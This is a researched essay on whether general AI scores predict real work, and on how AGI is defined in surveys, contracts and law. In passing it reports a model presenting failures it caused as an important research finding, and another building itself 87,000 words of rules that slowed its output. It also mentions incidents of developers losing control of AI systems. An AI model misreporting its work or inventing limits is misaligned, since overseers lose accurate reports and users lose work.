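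By contrast, the same model did poorly on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which uses 240 finished projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

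A single intelligence score for GPT-5.2 could not have predicted both its 71% on GDPval and its 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use paid professionals as the standard and count a tie as a success, so the gap must come mainly from the kinds of work they include. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets with clear instructions, while many Remote Labor Index projects require video, sound or 3D designs made in professional software. When the index was launched, evaluators judged 45.6% of failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, and some were both.

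By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. By then the testers were also giving each model a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50. The rise therefore reflects better software and more money as well as better models.

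The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until the overall pass rate matched the human one, then used it on two newer models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its three-dimensional model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the design file. The AI judge still ranked the models in almost the right order. General scores can likewise rank models well without showing how many jobs a client would accept.

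#### Where the pass mark falls

Success rates also depend on how good the work has to be. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), models produced at least minimally sufficient work (7 on the grading scale) in about 65% of tasks by late 2025. When the pass mark was 9 ("superior"), their chance of success never exceeded 50%, however long the task. An employer who needs a document fit for a client should therefore expect a lower success rate from the same model than one who needs a rough summary.

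Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports each model's average score and pass rate on 122 professional tasks in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks, presumably because it gets partial credit for many that it doesn't complete. GPT-6 Astra averages 73.1% and passes 42.6%. The pass rates of the top six models are within about five points, or six tasks, of each other, so their order could easily change with a different set of tasks.

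#### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, which maintains the best-known general index, has also checked it against its own researchers' work. In an essay it published, researcher Anson Ho tried to have AI do his job, and the models failed all of his tasks. He proposed repeating such trials regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger version in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each got 11 tasks from areas including graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. The models had about as much background as a new employee, their own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no help.

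The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

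In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's own index. A top general score was therefore not enough to predict acceptable work at one small research organisation.

This test has its own biases. Eleven tasks from one employer are a tiny sample of work, and the people who set the standard also did the grading. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always make them look less useful than they are. The results partly matched the general ranking, since models with freely available weights, which usually score lower on the index, struggled even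 with the well-defined tasks.

The tests discussed here also leave out much of what a job involves. Epoch AI reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents, in February 2026 and judged their tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. APEX-Agents gives models work from banking, consulting and law, with many irrelevant files to search through, but about 90% of its tasks need only a written answer. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that involves talking to the client.

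### A general score or a specific one

When models are far apart, a general score is a good first guide to which will do better at real work. Few employers would go wrong by choosing GPT-6 Astra over GPT-4 for almost anything. Choosing between leading models is harder. In October 2026, Astra scored 169 on the Epoch index and Fable 5.1 scored 166. When the index was launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so Astra's three-point lead would mean it could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. But the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's eleven work tasks. That may be too few tasks to reveal the difference, or the difference may not matter for that work.

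Scores for a specific field can also rank models differently from the general score. Epoch calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general one. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared Astra with Fable 5.1 soon after Astra's release. Astra had the higher general score, 166 to 164, and a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A software company that chose by general score would have bought the weaker model for its purpose, at least on these benchmarks.

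GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, shows the same pattern on an unrelated test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Both ways of choosing fields are reasonable for some readers, but someone who works in real estate would learn very little from GDPx.

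This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' result, in which a relevant coding benchmark predicted horizons badly and the general estimate predicted them well, because the two findings concern different comparisons. Ho and colleagues' models covered a wide range of ability, so general progress accounted for most of the differences. Specific skills matter more among models of similar ability. Lee's software index also combines several benchmarks, so the quirks of any one of them affect it less.

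A sensible buyer would therefore use a general score to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by testing the models on the actual work. Those tests should measure whole jobs and not only their parts, because a model can have a high average score on the parts of a job and still almost never finish it.

### A job with ten steps

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of finishing the job is the product of their separate chances:

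P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

On a ten-step task, a model with uneven abilities might succeed 99% of the time on nine steps and 30% of the time on the tenth, an average of 92%. A model with even abilities might succeed 92% of the time on every step. A benchmark that tested the steps separately would give both models the same score.

| | Jagged model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 27% | 43% |
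| A person does one step, chosen at random | 34% | 47% |
| A person does the step the jagged model is worst at | 91% | 47% |

(The person makes no errors.)

When the models work alone, the jagged one is much worse. A jagged model always does worse than an even one with the same average, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. If a person does the weak step, the jagged model becomes by far the better choice. A company that wants to replace a worker and one that wants to assist a worker could therefore both be right to choose different models.

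The jagged model's advantage depends on the person knowing which step is weak. If the person picks a step at random, the model finishes only 34% of jobs and falls behind again. It pulls ahead once the person identifies the weak step in more than about 31% of jobs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' consultants had to make this judgment, and on the brand case too many of them trusted GPT-4 with the step they should have done themselves. Vafa and colleagues' work suggests this happens because people expect a model to be weak at the same steps as a person.

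Repeated attempts change the result too. If something can recognise a successful step and each model gets three independent tries at every step, the even model finishes more than 99% of jobs and the jagged one 66%. The 66% may be too high, because a model that lacks an ability will tend to fail in the same way every time. In real jobs, however, one weak step often doesn't ruin the whole. A weak paragraph makes a report worse but not worthless, and in such cases the average across steps predicts the result better than the product does.

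Epoch's work test is closer to the strict case, because Epoch needed models to meet all the criteria and they met 65%. If a task had ten independent criteria, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten about once in 74 attempts.

### One expert's trials of Fable 5.2

As simple weaknesses disappear, the remaining weak step may be harder to identify. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school and a co-author of the 2023 consultant study, has used the phrase "Jagged AGI" since April 2025. He applied it then to models that were superhuman in some areas and so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to tell which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025). He used it again in November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), but described the unevenness differently. He defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks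 on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He thinks the gaps no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts.

Mollick reached this view by giving the model difficult projects in several fields. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code that controls the keyboard and wrote six playable games on the first try. He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter telling equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students.

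The gaps were clearest when Mollick asked for an enjoyable online version of a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. After he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out, so it could do every step of the ten-step job except judging whether the result was good.

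A Chinese account of the trials, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes a similar failure on a larger scale. Fable 5.2 could carry a complicated task through to the end but failed to recognize when to stop. Mollick had it direct a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, many on the same themes. He told it to stop making new ones and polish what it had. Over the next few days, output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to around ten, and he discovered that the system had built itself a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

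Trials like these are good evidence that a model can do something. One working set of games on an unfamiliar device is enough to refute the claim that Fable 5.2 can only repeat documented procedures. But the trials are poor evidence of how often the model succeeds, because Mollick chose the projects, knew that AI had produced the results when he judged them, and did not give people the same tasks. His judgement of a business plan also carries more weight than his judgement of a commentary on Auden. He stopped the business before it could make or lose any money, so he tested the plan but not the model's ability to run a company.

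Some outside evidence comes from Turner (2026), who adapted one of Mollick's prompts in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* and got a working demonstration of DNA sequencing in about 15 minutes, without any follow-up. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found Mollick's examples convincing but couldn't afford to test them. Epoch's crowded chart supports the view that taste is a weak point. Astra's misread experiment supports it less well, because it began with a mistake in a setting, and only the failure to notice that mistake was a matter of judgement.

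Mollick isn't sure the course website revealed a fault in the model. He hadn't described what he wanted in much detail, and a human designer might also have started with something he disliked. To find out whether the model's poor taste or the vague request was responsible, researchers would have to give the same brief to several designers and models, and have people judge the first drafts without knowing who or what made them.

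## General intelligence as a threshold in forecasts, contracts and law

A forecast, a payment or a legal duty has sometimes depended on whether a system counts as generally intelligent, whereas nothing depends on Mollick's verdict that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. In those cases, people have had to define general intelligence in exact words. Surveys show how much the wording matters, because researchers can change the wording of a question and keep most of the questionnaire the same.

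### Two wordings of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Each researcher received one of two randomly assigned versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything. One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both versions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

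The researchers forecast that full automation would become feasible 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. It should become feasible no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that outperforms people at every task should also outperform them at every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who put full automation 122 years away.

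| Survey | Even chance of machines better at every task | Even chance of every occupation being automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reached 50%, so they are not the median respondent's dates. A date calculated this way can move a long way when few people change their minds. Suppose 45% of respondents are sure that machines will do everything by 2050, and the rest are sure that it won't happen before 2150. The average stays at 45% for a century, so the forecast is later than 2150. If the first group grows to 55%, the forecast drops to 2050 or earlier. This may partly explain why the date for full automation moved by 48 years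 between 2022 and 2023. Half the respondents gave probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead, so 2116 is partly an extrapolation. But the averaging can't fully explain why the 50% dates differ, because the dates for a 10% chance differ too, at 2027 and 2037.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
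- Respondents to the version about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go.
- Some may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.
- Some may have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption.

A former employee of AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, weighs these explanations in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and doubts the first because few respondents would have read the wording so closely. The essay's best guess is that people imagine a "task" as narrow and well specified, while a job also includes unwritten responsibilities.

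That guess fits Epoch's trials of real work, in which the best models met most of the criteria but completed no task to an employee's standard. If respondents had this difference in mind, the two groups answered different questions and neither was confused. The essay proposes using the existing data to check whether people who happened to get harder example tasks also gave later dates for "every task". Until someone does this, "researchers expect AGI by 2047" and "researchers expect AGI by 2116" are equally fair summaries of the survey.

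Respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That is three years later than the survey's forecast for machines being better at every task, though different people answered the two questions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent. OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, about 24 years ahead of the mathematical forecast. Experts disagree about specific questions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30% at most, but now that AI has solved one, everyone can see who was closer.

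### A longer definition

The obvious way to fix a vague forecasting question about AGI is to define the term in more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

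This wording specifies much that the older survey left open, including which people and which tasks count. It also disqualifies a jagged system that falls short in even one occupation. But a footnote in the same article describes the question as being about the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description sets a higher standard of skill but does not require success in every occupation, so a system could easily meet one description years before the other.

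The survey asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did, rather than asking directly when such a system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave the same chance and the year 2047. The experts' 2050 is the year by which agreement has a 50% chance if it happens before 2100, so the overall chance by then is only about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The conditional chance rises to 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% between those years. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, the Institute had already reworded an earlier result because it was a forecast of what panelists would say and not a direct probability.

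Forecast dates for AGI depend as much on who is asked as on how the question defines it. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a forecasting exercise whose participants chose to take part, the median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 20 years earlier than the panel's date for a definition that is, if anything, less demanding. Much of the disagreement about AGI must therefore be about the pace of progress, and no definition will remove it.

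The panel's dates may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters had done worse. The median expert on the panel predicted that the longest software task a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Forecasters can learn from a question like this within weeks, rather than waiting decades to find out whether 2050 was right.

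### The AGI clause

If a contract's terms depend on an event, both sides need to be able to recognise it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The public definition of AGI, taken from OpenAI's charter, was based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

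A 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are far easier to check than generality, although "could generate" leaves some room for argument. But the test no longer measured intelligence, because a system that only discovered drugs might pass it and one that matched people at everything might fail if competitors sold the same thing at cost.

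In October 2025 the companies replaced the test with a procedure in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft would have to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration.

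The announcement said a panel would decide, but it gave the members no rule for weighing a model's strengths against its weaknesses. Years of payments could have depended on whether most of them judged a model by its average ability or by its weakest one.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they dropped both two months later. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. The published terms no longer tied any right or payment to AGI when Brockman welcomed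 the "AGI era" in September.

The companies were renegotiating many other terms, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so dropping the clause doesn't prove that nobody could have applied it. But both companies had unusually good access to the models and a great deal of money at stake. They chose calendar dates and a cap over a test of general intelligence, and said that the new terms were more predictable.

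### Generality in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and doesn't mention AGI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is a standard of breadth, so a model can meet it while being worse than people at everything. That makes sense in a law about models that other companies build into their products. But the Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how much skill counts as competent.

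In practice, regulators fall back on size. The Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as significantly general. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. A model is presumptively general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A common approximation for language models is

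C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³, so it would have qualified. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and may pose risks to society as a whole. Its developer must then test it for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

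Compute has advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and two engineers will get about the same answer. It is also related to general performance, since Kearns found that larger models tend to have higher general scores.

Training compute doesn't show which capabilities a model has. Two models with the same compute get the same legal presumption even if one was trained heavily on virology and the other on novels. The requirement of generality also leaves out specialized models. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the lower threshold, but it generates genetic sequences rather than language or images. A dangerous model of this kind could fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, though other laws might cover it.

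A model can also gain strengths with little or no extra training compute. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, and it more than doubled the small Nemotron model's score on olympiad programming problems. Changes to the software around a model, like the one that raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, need no training compute.

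The EU AI Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk after considering its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. If one model leads in chemistry and another in programming, the definition doesn't make clear whether a third must match one or both.

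### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI developers' safety policies avoid this problem by setting thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement separately. A model reached the "high" threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar threshold. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold, and it didn't need to decide whether the model was generally intelligent to do so.

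These thresholds also require judgement, since someone has to decide who counts as a novice and how much help is meaningful. But researchers can run a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, while no comparable experiment exists for "significant generality".

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a more general limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, want laboratories to agree on how smart superintelligence may become and to have safeguards in place before each increase. Enforcing this would require a common scale of intelligence, and when models have uneven capabilities, which laboratories had to stop would depend on the tasks chosen for that scale and how they were weighted. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published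 days later, instead recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. A regulator could apply a ban on a specific capability to any model, however uneven its abilities, but the ban would not cover capabilities that nobody had listed.

#### Peaks, floors and warnings

Morris and colleagues argue that regulators should watch both a model's strongest and weakest abilities. Their first reason is that a model can develop a dangerous strength while it is still weak in other areas. A model that is superb at finding flaws in software, but has little grasp of context, could threaten banks or power grids before anyone has prepared a defence. It could also do damage by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Its weaknesses offer some protection, because it needs people's help to carry out a plan that spans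 several fields.

That protection is much stronger against a model acting alone than against misuse. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, the jagged model usually failed alone but nearly always succeeded when a person did its weakest step. A criminal can do that step or give it to a second model. If two models are each 99% reliable at every step but one, and their weak steps differ, a user who gives each step to the better model will finish the job about 90% of the time.

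The second part of the argument is that a rising floor, meaning improvement in a model's weakest abilities, is a warning sign. Planning a biological attack takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and practical organisation, so improvement in a model's weakest abilities may matter more than another gain in its best one. Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make new peaks more likely, because specialised skills have more to build on. They expect jagged systems mostly to assist workers, while smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly.

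They offer these as hypotheses, and the evidence for them is uneven. Events in 2026 support the claim that peaks can come first. Microsoft points to several incidents in the previous six months in which developers lost control of AI systems, and to critical security flaws found with AI's help. In the same period, no model met Epoch's standard for an employee. The claim that a higher floor leads to new peaks is harder to assess, because developers work on many skills at once. Tracking the jaggedness index, J, would not be enough, because it falls when a model's weaknesses improve or when its strengths decline.

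### Milestones in place of AGI

If specific thresholds work better for safety policies, they might work better everywhere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, by comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They think AGI's arrival will not be obvious and will not have immediate effects.

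Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Definitions based on economic impact depend on conditions in the world as much as on the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Definitions based on humanlike understanding refer to something inside the system that no one knows how to observe. Definitions based on benchmarks reward developers for beating the benchmarks. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

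The September 2026 announcements fit their prediction that nobody would be able to point to the moment. But their argument proves less than it seems to, because a useful threshold doesn't have to mark a sudden change. A person's judgement doesn't suddenly change when they turn 18, but the law uses that birthday because it is roughly right and anyone can check it. AGI is a poor legal or contractual threshold because it can't be checked in the same way.

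Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different objection in a 2025 paper that asks researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They think the word creates an illusion of agreement and lets researchers put off deciding what a system should be able to do and for whom, a delay they call "generality debt". They want the field to set several more specific goals instead. Their objection would hold even if someone found a perfect test for AGI, because AGI could still be the wrong goal for research.

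Toner offers actual replacements. She suggests that people who expect AGI to change everything should name the development they have in mind:

- fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason

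Each item comes with a reason to care about it, unlike "AGI", but some are clearer than others. "As adaptable as people" does not specify which people or which tasks, and researchers have no accepted test for consciousness. Self-sufficiency would be easier to recognise, but a warning at that point would come too late.

#### How clear is "fully automated AI research"?

Researchers have done the most work on the first item on Toner's list. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". They place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This range can't fairly be compared with the much larger 69-year gap between the two survey wordings, because here one small team applied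 several methods to much of the same evidence. The team's views had also changed quickly. Three months earlier, the member who expected the fastest progress gave an even chance of reaching the milestone before 2029.

The definition still has weaknesses. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to run the test, so it will stay hypothetical. Other organisations also use different thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement required either a superhuman research agent or the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time. AI research also requires many skills, and a model could write all the code but still choose poor experiments. Research is therefore "fully automated" only when the model's weakest necessary skill reaches the required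 level, which is the capability floor applied to a much shorter list of skills.

This milestone has a measurable effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, but making it doesn't require deciding which tasks count as research. It also revealed a mistake in the team's earlier forecasts, since even the fastest had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November 2026.

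A broader milestone brings back the old ambiguity. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that dominates top experts, which they describe once as able to automate all white-collar work and once as better than top experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions are close to the two wordings that divided the researchers in 2023.

#### What a list leaves out

One argument for keeping a single term is Irving's point that even a vaguely defined goal can set a direction. Another is that "AGI" is familiar to people who will never read a definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher. That familiarity has some value in public debate, but people can recognize the term without agreeing on what it means.

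A stronger reason is that a list contains only what its writers thought of. The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones, including folding laundry, learning Atari games and writing a high-school history essay. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a single program that people could ask to attempt most of the written tasks on the list, but none of the milestones described such a program.
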